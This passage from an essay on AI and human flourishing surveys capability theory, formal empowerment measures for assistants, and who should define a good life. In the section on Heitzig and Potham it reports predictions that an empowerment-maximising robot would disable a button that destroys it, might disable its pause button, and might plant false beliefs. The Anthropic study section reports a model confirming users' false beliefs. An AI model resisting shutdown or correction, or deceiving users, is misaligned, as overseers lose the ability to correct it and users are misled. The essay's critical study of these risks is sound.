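| Largest total from 20 hours | 20 and 0 | 16 and 0 | 16 |
| Equal results from 20 hours | 5.5 and 14.5 | 4.4 and 4.4 | 8.7 |
| Equal results from extra hours | 10 and 26.7 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
| Removing Samira's barriers | 10 and 10 | 8 and 8 | 16 |

To maximise the number of useful hours from its original 20, the clinic would give them all to Helen. It could equalise useful hours by moving some of Helen's hours to Samira, but Helen would lose almost half of hers. Giving Samira 16.7 extra hours would avoid this loss. The clinic could also add Samira's first language and lend her a phone of her own, which raises the useful share of her hours from 30% to 80%, as the last row shows.

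Removing the barriers is better than adding hours, even at the same cost. Samira won't ask about contraception on a phone her mother-in-law also uses, however many hours she has. Useful hours are also only a rough sign of the capability that matters, which is being able to find out what is wrong and do something about it. If the assistant tells both women to see a doctor this week and only Helen can take time off work, they are still unequal. But if Samira has every opportunity to use the assistant and prefers to ask her sister, who is a nurse, the clinic owes her nothing more.

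### Nussbaum's ten entitlements

The example leaves open which capabilities people are owed. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives a list of ten, which she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires:

- life, meaning a life of normal length
- bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
- bodily integrity, including free movement, safety from violence and choice about reproduction
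- senses, imagination and thought, with an adequate education and free expression
- emotions, including love, grief and justified anger
- practical reason, or forming one's own idea of a good life and planning for it
- affiliation, or living with others and having their respect as an equal
- other species, or living with concern for animals, plants and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, including political participation, property and work on equal terms

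Some of Nussbaum's capabilities overlap with VanderWeele's domains of flourishing, such as health and relationships. But Nussbaum also includes safety from assault, protection from discrimination and a say in politics, all of which concern how other people treat a person.

Nussbaum holds that every citizen is entitled to a threshold level of each capability, and that no society is fully just, however rich, unless it guarantees this. The rule is non-compensatory, like Ahn's rule for excluding AI systems that violate rights, so a government cannot make up for denying women the vote by improving their health. Suppose 5 useful hours with the assistant are enough for a patient to manage diabetes. The clinic must then get Samira from 3 useful hours to 5, either by giving her 16.7 hours in total or by raising the useful share of her hours from 30% to 50%. Helen's extra hours do not reduce what the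 clinic owes Samira.

Capabilities are also a test of whether people really have a right. Women in many countries have a legal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house. Nussbaum says these women don't have the right in the sense that matters for justice, and that governments must remove such obstacles as well as refrain from interfering. She praises India for reserving a third of the seats on village councils for women.

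### Why Sen would not fix a list

Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, declined to endorse a "fixed and final" list of capabilities. He argued that measuring poverty and assessing human rights call for different capabilities, and that people should choose and weigh them through public discussion. He speaks of the lives people "have reason to value", rather than any life they happen to want, because he thinks people can be wrong about their own good.

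Nussbaum replies that nobody can promote freedom in general, because freedoms conflict. When rich people can give large sums to political campaigns, for instance, other people's votes count for less. She also thinks some freedoms are bad. In a public discussion in 2001, Sen told her that freedom is good in itself but open to misuse, like male strength. She was not satisfied, because an employer's freedom to discriminate is unjust by definition. Software that lets a landlord screen out tenants by ethnicity gives him the same kind of unjust freedom, and a developer with no view about which freedoms matter might count that as a benefit.

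Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, adds that Sen's procedure isn't neutral either. Sen values public deliberation before anyone has deliberated about it, so he must also value the capabilities people need to take part, which probably include education and free speech.

Other philosophers, including David Crocker and Ingrid Robeyns, object that Nussbaum leaves too little for citizens to decide. She replies that the list is open to revision and deliberately abstract, so that each country can work out the details through its own legislature and courts. The list also protects the liberties people need to disagree with her. The Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics, can support a right to vote without using it.

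Sen and Nussbaum are closer than this dispute suggests, since Sen also gives health, education and political liberty great weight. For someone designing a particular product, Nussbaum's list is most useful as a reminder of what to ask about, and the people affected can then say what matters most to them. Williams and Wen (2021), in *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, used the list this way to review 17 research papers from a 2020 meeting on AI and human-robot interaction. Judging generously, they found that only five papers engaged with any of the ten capabilities. Most of the others had aims such as explainability or trustworthiness but didn't specify whom these would help.

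### A formal model of benefit and harm

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a mathematical model of how an AI system affects a person's freedom. They start with the resources she can obtain (x), which may include information and the AI system itself. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics (c) and on her society (s), neither of which she can change at the time. She chooses some way of using her resources (f), and the result is a bundle of functionings:

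b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom, Q, is the set of bundles she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them. London and Heidari judge each bundle, b, with two functions. The first, r(b), gives her level of each basic capability, such as the ten on Nussbaum's list, and θ is the minimum acceptable level of each. The bundles in Q that meet every minimum form her real freedom, Q∗. The second, v(b), scores each of her considered life goals separately. London and Heidari don't add these scores up, because they doubt that everything in a life can be measured on one scale. They use u for other preferences, such as passing wishes.

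Below, v(b′) ≥ v(b) means that b′ is at least as good as b for every goal, and v(b′) > v(b) means that it is also better for at least one. A prime (′) on a set, as in Q′, denotes the set after the AI system or another person has changed her situation. A change improves a set if every old option has a new one at least as good, and at least one has a new one that is better.

- Definition 1, maximal life plans: M(Q, v) contains every bundle b in Q for which Q has no b′ with v(b′) > v(b).
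- Condition 1: if Q∗ contained any bundles before the interaction, Q∗′ must contain at least one afterwards.
- Condition 2: for every b in M(Q, v), there must be some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b).
- Definition 2, beneficence: the interaction improves Q as judged by u, Q∗ as judged by r, or M(Q, v) as judged by v.
- Definition 3, weak benefit: it improves Q as judged by u.
- Definition 4, assistance through real freedom: it improves Q∗ as judged by r, taking account of the minimum levels.
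- Definition 5, assistance through life plans: every b in M(Q, v) has some b′ in Q′ that is at least as good as judged by v, and at least one b has a b′ that is better. This comparison also takes account of the minimum levels.

An interaction that breaks either condition is wrong, but one that meets both may still be impermissible. A benefit is meaningful if it meets Definition 4 or 5. A smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for her phone usually provides only a weak benefit, while a tool that lets a shopkeeper build the website she needs could advance her life plans.

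Suppose the clinic closes its telephone line once the assistant is running. If Samira could manage her diabetes only by talking to a nurse on that line, the closure violates Condition 1. If she can still stay healthy but can no longer get the advice she needs to train for a marathon, one of her main goals, the closure violates Condition 2. Any new options the assistant gives her do not make up for either loss.

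Definition 4 has a technical flaw. A person below even one minimum has an empty Q∗, so she has no old option for a new one to improve on. Lifting her above the minimum therefore does not count as assistance under the definition as written, although London and Heidari call this the most significant kind of benefit. They could fix this by counting any change from an empty Q∗ to a non-empty one as assistance.

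#### Moral failures

Interfering with someone's choice can sometimes help her. London and Heidari give the example of a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, until his friend pulls him off. They think such paternalism is justified if the friend knows what the man would choose on reflection, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no way to tell him in time, and the interference does no more harm than it prevents. Software that someone installs to stop himself sending messages while drunk may also qualify. They distinguish such cases from five moral failures:

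- Unjustified paternalism: someone restricts a person's options for her own good without meeting all four requirements. For example, a son puts a monitoring device in the home of his mother, who values privacy more than safety.
- Coercion: someone narrows a person's choices by force or threats, with no right to do so. A dominant job site might demand private data from anyone who wants to see vacancies.
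- Deception: someone controls what a person knows so that she chooses what he prefers. A developer might hide how much an assistant records.
- Exploitation: someone steers a person's choices for material gain, without regard to her life plans. Social media companies may profit from attention even when heavy use harms their users.
- Domination: someone has enough power over a person's information or circumstances to make her serve his goals, whatever her own are. Controlling what a platform shows voters could give someone this power.

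Domination is the general category. Paternalism and exploitation are forms of it, and people often use coercion or deception to carry them out.

The model is much better at describing how one person is wronged than at comparing people. If the clinic keeps its telephone line, for example, the assistant can meet both conditions while giving Helen 8 useful hours and Samira 3. London and Heidari acknowledge that the model doesn't settle whose interests should come first, and that a product could help many privileged people while neglecting those with greater needs. They leave this question of justice to future work.

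### Finding the assumptions in a design

In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) want developers to ask which conversion factors people need to benefit from a system, and how the design accounts for them. This focus on conversion factors makes it easier to see why Samira gets less. The developers of her assistant assumed that users would have a private phone and speak fluently.

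Ratti and Graves apply these questions to the algorithm described earlier, which used the cost of past care to predict illness. Its developers in effect assumed that everyone had the conversion factors for getting care in the United States, such as a job, insurance and a nearby clinic.

Their longer example is an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose patients from medical records. The meals are of little use to someone without a freezer or a microwave. The developers may also prefer records that are easy to process over scanned ones full of errors, but the scanned records may come from poorer areas. A missing test result may mean that the patient had no transport to the clinic, ignored her doctor's advice or tested herself at home.

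Ratti and Graves propose a four-step internal audit:

1. The developers document how they built the system.
2. Software searches the documents for passages that bear on conversion factors.
3. Ethicists or social scientists compare these passages with research on what users need in order to benefit.
4. They meet the developers to discuss changes to the design.

This is practical, but the software can only find what the developers wrote down. If nobody thought about shared phones, no passage will mention them. The auditors would have to start from patients' lives as well as the documents, as designers who use capability-sensitive methods try to do.

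### Measuring capabilities instead of resources

In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) argues that researchers on fair machine learning have often repeated the mistake Sen found in measures of resources. They choose something easy to count, such as a model's accuracy, and try to distribute it fairly. Lundgard separates what to distribute (the measure) from how to distribute it (the rule), and argues that a good rule cannot make up for a bad measure.

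If a recruitment site sends extra online job tests to disabled applicants to make up for past discrimination, a blind applicant whose screen reader doesn't work with the test gains nothing. Lundgard's other case is a 2018 project to improve text prediction for speakers of African American English. The researchers followed John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible, and treated accuracy as the resource. But some speakers might find such predictions insulting, especially if they use their dialect to set themselves apart. The researchers tested the system on online workers without asking whether they spoke the dialect, so the results could not show whether speakers would feel insulted.

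Defenders of Rawls can say that this was a poor application of his theory. Lundgard agrees that the application left out much of the theory, since Rawls gave basic liberties and fair opportunity priority over the difference principle, and meant his theory for the institutions of a whole society. Other defenders accept that people need different amounts of a resource and would compensate them through welfare programmes. That would help Samira if the programme paid for a phone, but someone would first have to look at what she can do to notice that she needed one.

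Lundgard adapts a five-step method from earlier work by Murphy and Gardoni. Developers and affected people choose the relevant capabilities together, then choose indicators for each. If they want numbers, they convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them, for example by averaging. They redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline.

Averaging a person's scores could hide a severe shortfall in one capability. Suppose Samira scores 0.9 for getting accurate answers, 0.8 for being able to reach a nurse and 0.1 for being able to speak privately. Her average is 0.6, so she would pass a baseline of 0.5 even though she can hardly ever speak privately. Developers who accept Nussbaum's view should apply the baseline to each score separately.

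### Objections and replies

Capabilities are difficult to observe. The clinic's records may show that a patient used the assistant for three hours, but not whether she could have used it for longer. Resources and functionings are usually easier to measure, and people who compare groups in public need measures that others can check. Lundgard replies that it is worth giving up some ease of measuring and checking if the simpler measure misses injustice. Sen suggests recording a functioning together with the alternatives the person had, so that fasting is distinguished from starving.

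These replies work fairly well for visible obstacles, such as a shared phone, but less well when an obstacle has changed what a person wants. A patient who has never had a private conversation with a doctor may say she doesn't need one. The clinic could offer her one and see whether she changes her mind, but it would have to change the service first.

A related complaint is that thresholds are arbitrary. Ratti and Graves say it isn't clear what Nussbaum's threshold is, and nothing in her theory shows that 5 useful hours are enough and 4.5 are not. Nussbaum leaves the details to each society, but a government might then set the level as low as suits its budget. Defenders can also say that any guaranteed minimum, including one based on rights, must be set somewhere, and that doubts about the exact level matter little for people far below any reasonable threshold.

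London and Heidari let the minimum depend on a person's characteristics, because some people have disabilities so profound that they could never reach the usual level. They should allow a lower minimum only when the usual one is truly impossible for that person to reach. Otherwise a developer could say that Samira's poor English lowers what the clinic owes her, although on Sen's view it is a reason to give her more help.

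The theory also leaves mostly open what justice requires once everyone is above the threshold. If Samira reaches 5 useful hours and Helen has 8, Nussbaum doesn't say whether the gap is unjust, since she offers only a partial and minimal account of justice. Elizabeth Anderson goes further and thinks people are owed whatever capabilities they need to escape oppression and take part as equal citizens. Lundgard's rising baseline would keep improving the position of those who have least. Sen doubts that a complete theory is necessary, because people can often tell which of two arrangements is less unjust without knowing what perfect justice would be. The clinic can tell that 8 useful hours each for Helen and Samira is less unjust than 8 for Helen and 3 for Samira at the same cost, but Sen's approach is less help if adding Samira's language means cutting Helen's hours.

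Trade-offs can also arise below the threshold. A clinic might have enough money to add Samira's language or to make the assistant usable by deaf patients, but not both. Nussbaum allows temporary priorities but insists that neglecting any central capability is a failure of justice. On her view, the clinic rightly still has an obligation to the group it didn't choose, but the view doesn't settle which group to help first.

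Finally, some critics think capability theorists pay too little attention to power. If the clinic consults patients after it has already decided what to build, they may take part without affecting the design. Robeyns replies that people can combine the capability approach with theories of power. Anyone applying the approach here would need to do so, because Samira could have all 8 useful hours and still be unable to stop the clinic from withdrawing the assistant next month.

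## Empowerment as the goal

Some AI researchers think the main goal of AI should be to increase people's power to pursue their own ends, while letting them decide what a good life is. An assistant built on this view would try to make it possible for Samira both to see more of her friends and to go back to college, without needing to know whether she ought to do either.

Making empowerment the goal avoids the charge of elitism that critics bring against objective lists of what makes a life good. It also doesn't require treating people's present wishes as final, which matters if people have adapted those wishes to limited options. And people's goals change, so an assistant that guesses at them will often guess wrong.

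However, "empowerment" means one thing in development studies and another in machine learning, and a system can increase one without the other.

### Choice, voice and control over resources

*Resources, Agency, Achievements* (Kabeer, 1999) defines women's empowerment as a process in which people gain the ability to make strategic life choices after being denied it. Strategic choices include whether to marry, but not which soap to buy. A rich man who buys a second car has more options, but he is no more empowered under this definition because nobody had denied him that choice.

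Kabeer divides the ability to choose into resources, agency and achievements. In her slides *Alternative frameworks*, the economist Rachel Glennerster lists money and social ties as resources, voice and decision-making as forms of agency, and better health as an achievement. If Samira's family buys her a phone but decides who she can call, she has gained a resource but hardly any agency.

Kabeer also separates empowerment from wellbeing. In a talk reported by the University of Canberra's BroadAgenda, she said that improvements in welfare and quality of life are good but "not necessarily about challenging power". Her definition of empowerment included voice and influence in one's community as well as in one's own life. To be empowered in this sense, Samira would need some say in how the clinic runs the assistant.

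### Measuring power in bits

The formal measure dates from 2005, when the computer scientists Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined empowerment as the largest mutual information achievable between an agent's actions and the resulting state of the world:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

Here, s is the person's present situation, A is what she does and S′ is the state that results. H is entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing her action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so E measures how much she could control, whether or not she does.

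Suppose a woman can reliably reach four rooms. If she chooses each equally often, an observer starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about where she will end up, and learning her choice removes all of it, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If an assistant opens a door to four more rooms, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Empowerment also depends on reliability. Suppose the eight rooms are in pairs, and half the time her powered wheelchair takes her to the wrong room of the pair. One bit of uncertainty about where she will end up then remains after she chooses, so her empowerment is back to 3 − 1 = 2 bits. If the assistant instead drove her to the room it rated best, her empowerment would be zero, even if the room was pleasant.

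### Helping people without guessing their goals

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to test this idea with real users. It gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. A robot that tries to infer a person's goal may open door B when she wants C, whereas one that maximises her empowerment opens both. It leaves A shut because she can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

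In one simulation, blocks trapped a person in the middle of a grid, and a robot could move the blocks. A robot that inferred the person's goal from two candidates, one of them correct, always got the person there, in 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was correct, the success rate fell to 55%, partly because the robot sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal. A robot that aimed to empower the person always succeeded but took 4.8 steps. Goal inference is therefore better when the robot has a short and accurate list of possible goals.

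Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. The players landed 33% of the time when the copilot's training had rewarded empowerment, and 17% when it had not. To save computing time, the researchers replaced the formula with a rough substitute, the spread of positions the craft could reach. When they gave this substitute too much weight, the copilot hovered and kept the player from landing, because landing ends further choice.

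*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the maximum in the formula with what the person actually does. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the person's actual choices and later states, added up over time with less weight on the distant future. The paper proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average level of success at people's goals. The proof assumes, among other things, that people's possible goals are spread evenly over every state of the world, which is plainly false of most people.

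In the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated cook scored 91 with the empowerment-based assistant, 69 with one that acted at random and 39 with one that tried to infer the cook's goals. No real people took part. Measuring empowerment by actual behaviour brings back some of the problem of adaptive preferences. If a woman never tries a door because her family has taught her not to, unlocking it may add nothing to her effective empowerment.

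### Language models that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code with one wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix.

Their method relies on predictability. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little control over the result, so the assistant may as well do it. The researchers took thousands of existing programs and cut each at a random point. A language model then estimated the probability of the text that followed, and they found the longest stretch of it that met this condition:

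−log(probability of the stretch, given the text so far) < η

They trained the assistant to write that stretch and stop. For example, it might finish the first line of a loop but leave the programmer to decide what the loop does. The threshold η sets how much uncertainty the assistant may accept.

When a second language model played the programmer, it solved hard problems nearly three times as often with an assistant trained this way as with one given ordinary fine-tuning. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred the empowering assistant to one without this training that could write up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Participants accepted 8.08% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowering one.

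These results are better evidence for the design than for the theory behind it. The empowering assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long, so participants may have preferred it only because it interrupted them less often and more briefly. Ellis and colleagues measured what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they could do more by the end. Predictability is also a poor guide to what an assistant should write outside programming. In a letter ending a marriage, "I will always care about you" is predictable, but the writer should probably decide for herself whether to say it.

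### Sharing power among several people

These experiments each had one person to help. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed a measure for many people at once. They first calculate each person's power, W, from the probability V(g) that she would achieve each goal g she might have:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

A person who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, each outcome has V = ½ and she has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

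The robot then combines everyone's power into a score:

U = −Σ 2^(−ξW)

The parameter ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality, and Heitzig and Potham use ξ = 1. A person with k guaranteed options then contributes −1/k, so a new option counts most for people who have few. The full version also discourages the robot from trading people's power now against their power later. The table applies the simple version to the two patients from the clinic.

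| Certain options for Helen and Samira | Power in bits | Total bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 4 | −0.625 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 1,024 and 1 | 10 and 0 | 10 | −1.001 |

The robot prefers scores closer to zero, so it would choose four options each. It would not reduce Samira's options from two to one, however many it could give Helen, because leaving anyone with a single option takes a full point off the score. Heitzig and Potham call this protecting a person's last binary choice, and relate it to minimal individual rights.

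The protection weakens as more people stand to gain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), a follow-up that derives the measure from axioms, proves that when everyone starts with two options, the protection holds against gains to k other people only if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, that is one other person, so the robot could take Samira's last choice if doing so gave two other patients five options each. To prevent this in a city of 1,000 people, a developer would have to raise ξ to about 10. Nussbaum's thresholds need no such adjustment because they don't depend on how many other people would gain.

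Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid with one robot and one person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. They also worked out on paper how such a robot would behave elsewhere:

- It would limit the number of options it offers, because people make mistakes when they have too many. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β is how reliably a person picks what she wants and ζ is the exponent in the formula for W. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six.
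- It would ask for confirmation. In one example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and the robot asks her to confirm once before it obeys.
- It would usually divide resources equally, unless concentrating them increased power very steeply.

Some of the other predictions are worrying. The robot would generally let people pause it, but it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it judged itself useful enough, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when doing so increased total human power. But the robot makes that calculation itself, and if it is wrong, people may need the button to correct it. Heitzig and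 Potham call for independent experts to try to break the whole approach.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of them.

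They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A single transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so they mainly measured the potential for three kinds of harm:

- **Reality distortion:** Claude might confirm a user's belief that his colleagues and the government are conspiring against him. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic.
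- **Value judgment distortion:** a user might rely on Claude to decide whether her partner is a bad person. Severe cases were the next most common.
- **Action distortion:** a user might send romantic messages that Claude has written, word for word. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 6,000 conversations, as the news site BOOM reports in *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

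The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had typically sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

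Sharma and colleagues studied users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, probably because many had already noticed the mistake.

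A company that trained a model on these ratings alone might therefore make it more disempowering. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, the preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers from Claude. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share that were disempowering.

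The rates cover only one company's product, and they are rough because the classifiers made mistakes and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. The potential for disempowerment rose in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say whether the models, the users or which conversations were rated had changed.

Sharma and colleagues' definition differs from both the formal measure and Kabeer's definition. A man who receives a ready-made love letter has one more thing he can send, so on the formal measure he has probably gained power. Sharma and colleagues would ask whether the letter expresses what he feels. They also hold that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his values. Kabeer would hardly call him empowered, because he still can't make the choices that matter most.

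### Options worth having

If the four new rooms in the earlier example were broom cupboards, the woman would still gain one bit. Her total also depends on how finely the developer describes the world. If each chair counts as a separate place to be, delivering a few chairs would count as empowering her. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a badly chosen level of detail or set of goals could lead a system into "wishful thinking".

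Myers and colleagues raise the harder case of having a child, which limits where a couple can go on holiday. Nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children for that reason. People also often value marriage and demanding careers partly because they close off other options. An assistant that kept every option open would block these choices, much as the copilot refused to land.

Heitzig and Potham have a partial answer. Their robot would eventually obey an irreversible command, because if it never did, the person would never really have had that option. For example, an assistant that prevented a couple from having children would take away their power to become parents. But the robot also has a reason to delay, since people keep the power to decide until they decide. Delay may be useful before someone deletes her files, but it could be cruel to a couple who have little time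 left to conceive.

The robot could also give more weight to the options a person cares about. Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could gradually learn people's actual goals and include them in its calculations. This would solve the problem of the broom cupboards, but the robot would again be guessing what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid. Asking the woman which rooms she wants to visit is simpler, and she could change her answer.

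### Power over other people

Suppose an employer asks an assistant to work out which of his staff are organising a union. The answer would give him new options, but the organisers might lose their jobs. An assistant that empowered only its user would help him. Myers and colleagues warn developers to consider whom they empower, given how unequally people already hold power. They also note that someone could reverse the objective to weaken a political opponent.

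Heitzig and Potham would reply by counting everyone. The organisers would lose options, and the score gives extra weight to people with few options, so a robot using it would probably refuse. But Heitzig and Potham haven't yet studied how people's power over one another affects the results. Their formula also counts the employer's ability to punish his staff as a gain for him, so it is open to Nussbaum's objection to promoting freedom in general. Developers could exclude such power from the score. Sharma and colleagues similarly excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, arguing that a model should not empower people to do harm.

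A person may also have many options only because someone else permits them. If Samira's clinic will probably keep the assistant, the probabilities in Heitzig and Potham's formula are high and she counts as powerful, even though she has no say in whether the clinic keeps it. In their 2025 design, people plan for the worst thing the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make binding promises. A stricter measure could treat the clinic the same way and count Samira as secure only once the clinic had bound itself to consult patients before withdrawing the assistant. That would bring the formal measure closer to what Kabeer means by voice.

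### Choosing to let others decide

Most people are happy to let an accountant or a satnav make some decisions for them. Making every choice themselves would be exhausting, and an assistant that insisted on it would be paternalistic. Supporters of empowerment can accept such delegation. Heitzig and Potham's robot limits the number of options, and Ellis and colleagues' assistant does the routine typing. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars has lost no power if she has GPS, and that deferring to others is harmful only when it distorts her beliefs or leads her away from her values.

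Sharma and colleagues admit that users may rate disempowering conversations highly because they want to defer. If so, a company that trained Claude to withhold its verdicts would be overriding its users' wishes for their own good. Withholding a verdict can also do harm. A woman who describes being hit and asks whether this is abuse needs a plain answer, and telling her to consult her own values could leave her in danger. Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first in a crisis.

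The best reply is that people can hand over a choice and later take it back. A man who lets an assistant choose his pension fund can look at the results next year and change his mind. He is in a worse position if Claude persuades him that his neighbours are spying on him, because he will then judge Claude's advice partly by that belief. The ratings fit this distinction, since users marked down conversations they regretted but not those that had misled them. Developers who want to empower people should therefore worry most about false beliefs and decisions that are hard to reverse, and much less about how many decisions people make for themselves.

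## Who decides what counts as flourishing

An assistant that aims at people's flourishing needs some idea of what flourishing is, and somebody has to supply it. If the developer supplies a definite account, the assistant will press it on users who live by a different one whenever they ask for advice. If the developer lets each user define flourishing, the assistant can aim only at what the user wants.

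Two complaints about flourishing appear in Free the People's *What Are We Flourishing For?*, an opinion column by Taylor Lewis. Lewis objects that flourishing "lacks a fixed point", since a glutton could take it to mean endless cakes and a fanatic could take it to mean the freedom to stone unbelievers. Lewis is responding to the Catholic theologian Paul Griffiths, who has nearly the opposite worry. Griffiths thinks talk of flourishing leads people to divide life into damage and repair, when loss is part of human life. He would probably not want an AI assistant that treated his grief as a fault to correct.

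### Neutrality, perfectionism and a partial list

Political philosophers have long debated the same problem about the state. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that people who reason freely and in good faith will keep disagreeing about the good life, so a government could make them all accept one account only by force. He concluded that it should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could all reasonably accept. Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which, for example, a Catholic and an atheist both support religious freedom, each for their own reasons.

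This is neutrality of aim. Rawls did not think a state could also be neutral in its effects. A school that teaches children their constitutional rights may make it harder for a strict sect to keep its young people, even if nobody intended that.

Joseph Raz defended the opposing view, perfectionism, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought governments may help people to live well and discourage worthless ways of life. He also believed that there are many good lives, so a monk and a father of five may both live well, and that people must choose among such lives for themselves. But he thought a choice between worthless options did little for anyone, so a government may subsidise orchestras and need not subsidise casinos. He opposed using force to stop people harming only themselves, because it would damage the autonomy that the government was supposed to support.

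Nussbaum objects that a government which ranks its citizens' ways of life fails to respect those who reasonably live by another ranking. With her list of ten capabilities, she tries to avoid such a ranking without being vague. The list specifies what everyone must be able to do but leaves them to decide what to do with those freedoms. She offers it as something people could accept from within many religions and philosophies.

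### An assistant with users in many cultures

Suppose a company sells one general assistant in a hundred countries. Samira, the clinic patient who shares a phone with her husband's family, asks it whether to accept a college place or stay home to look after her mother-in-law.

If the company followed Rawls, its assistant would set out what matters on each side and recommend neither. If the company followed Raz, the assistant could say that both lives are worthwhile, but it might speak up if Samira were considering giving up college to gamble online. On Nussbaum's view, the assistant should make sure that Samira really could go to college, by telling her about grants and home carers, and then leave the decision to her.

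None of these answers is neutral in effect. Even the first treats the decision as Samira's, while her family may think it belongs to the household. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that some cultures openly reject individual agency and free thinking, so no developer can design from a neutral standpoint. They suggest relying on values that recur across many cultures, including safety, relationships, agency, making sense of one's life and belonging to a moral community. The list is similar to Nussbaum's but shorter, and some people will reject parts of it too. But giving Samira a choice her family would deny her is a much smaller imposition than making the choice for her.

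A company also differs from a state. Rawls was concerned with laws that people cannot escape, but nobody has to buy a particular assistant. A small publisher could sell an assistant that gives openly Catholic advice without wronging anyone, just as it could sell a Catholic magazine. The case for restraint is stronger when a company has hundreds of millions of users and few rivals, and strongest when a public agency requires people to use its assistant to claim benefits.

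Laukkonen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. It can present the whole range of defensible answers, answer from a perspective the user picks, or vary its answers in the proportions found in a population. The last would suit a researcher simulating an opinion poll. It would be a strange way to advise Samira, because if 60% of people favoured college, whether the model recommended it to her would depend on chance.

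### Goals written by users and communities

Positive alignment's main answer is that users should set the goals themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help her pursue her own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those aims. One user might choose an assistant that just follows instructions, and another might choose one that keeps her to her plan to learn Greek.

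Communities could adapt systems as well. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online forum might have a council that decides how strict its AI agents should be. Oversight would be shared among many institutions. Governments would set broad outcomes and license private regulators to check that they are met, while professional bodies and citizens' assemblies would contribute standards. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that knowledge of what makes a life good is scattered and local, so any central authority that tried to define it would become paternalistic or authoritarian. They contrast their plan with China's approach, which legally requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

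This is a good answer to the problem of a single company imposing its tastes, but it depends on how far users can change a model. Laukkonen and colleagues cite 2023 studies in which models' default answers over-represented the views of Western, liberal and educated people, and steering the models towards other groups' views only partly worked. Models have improved a great deal since, but many users will never change the default, so whoever sets it still has much of the power.

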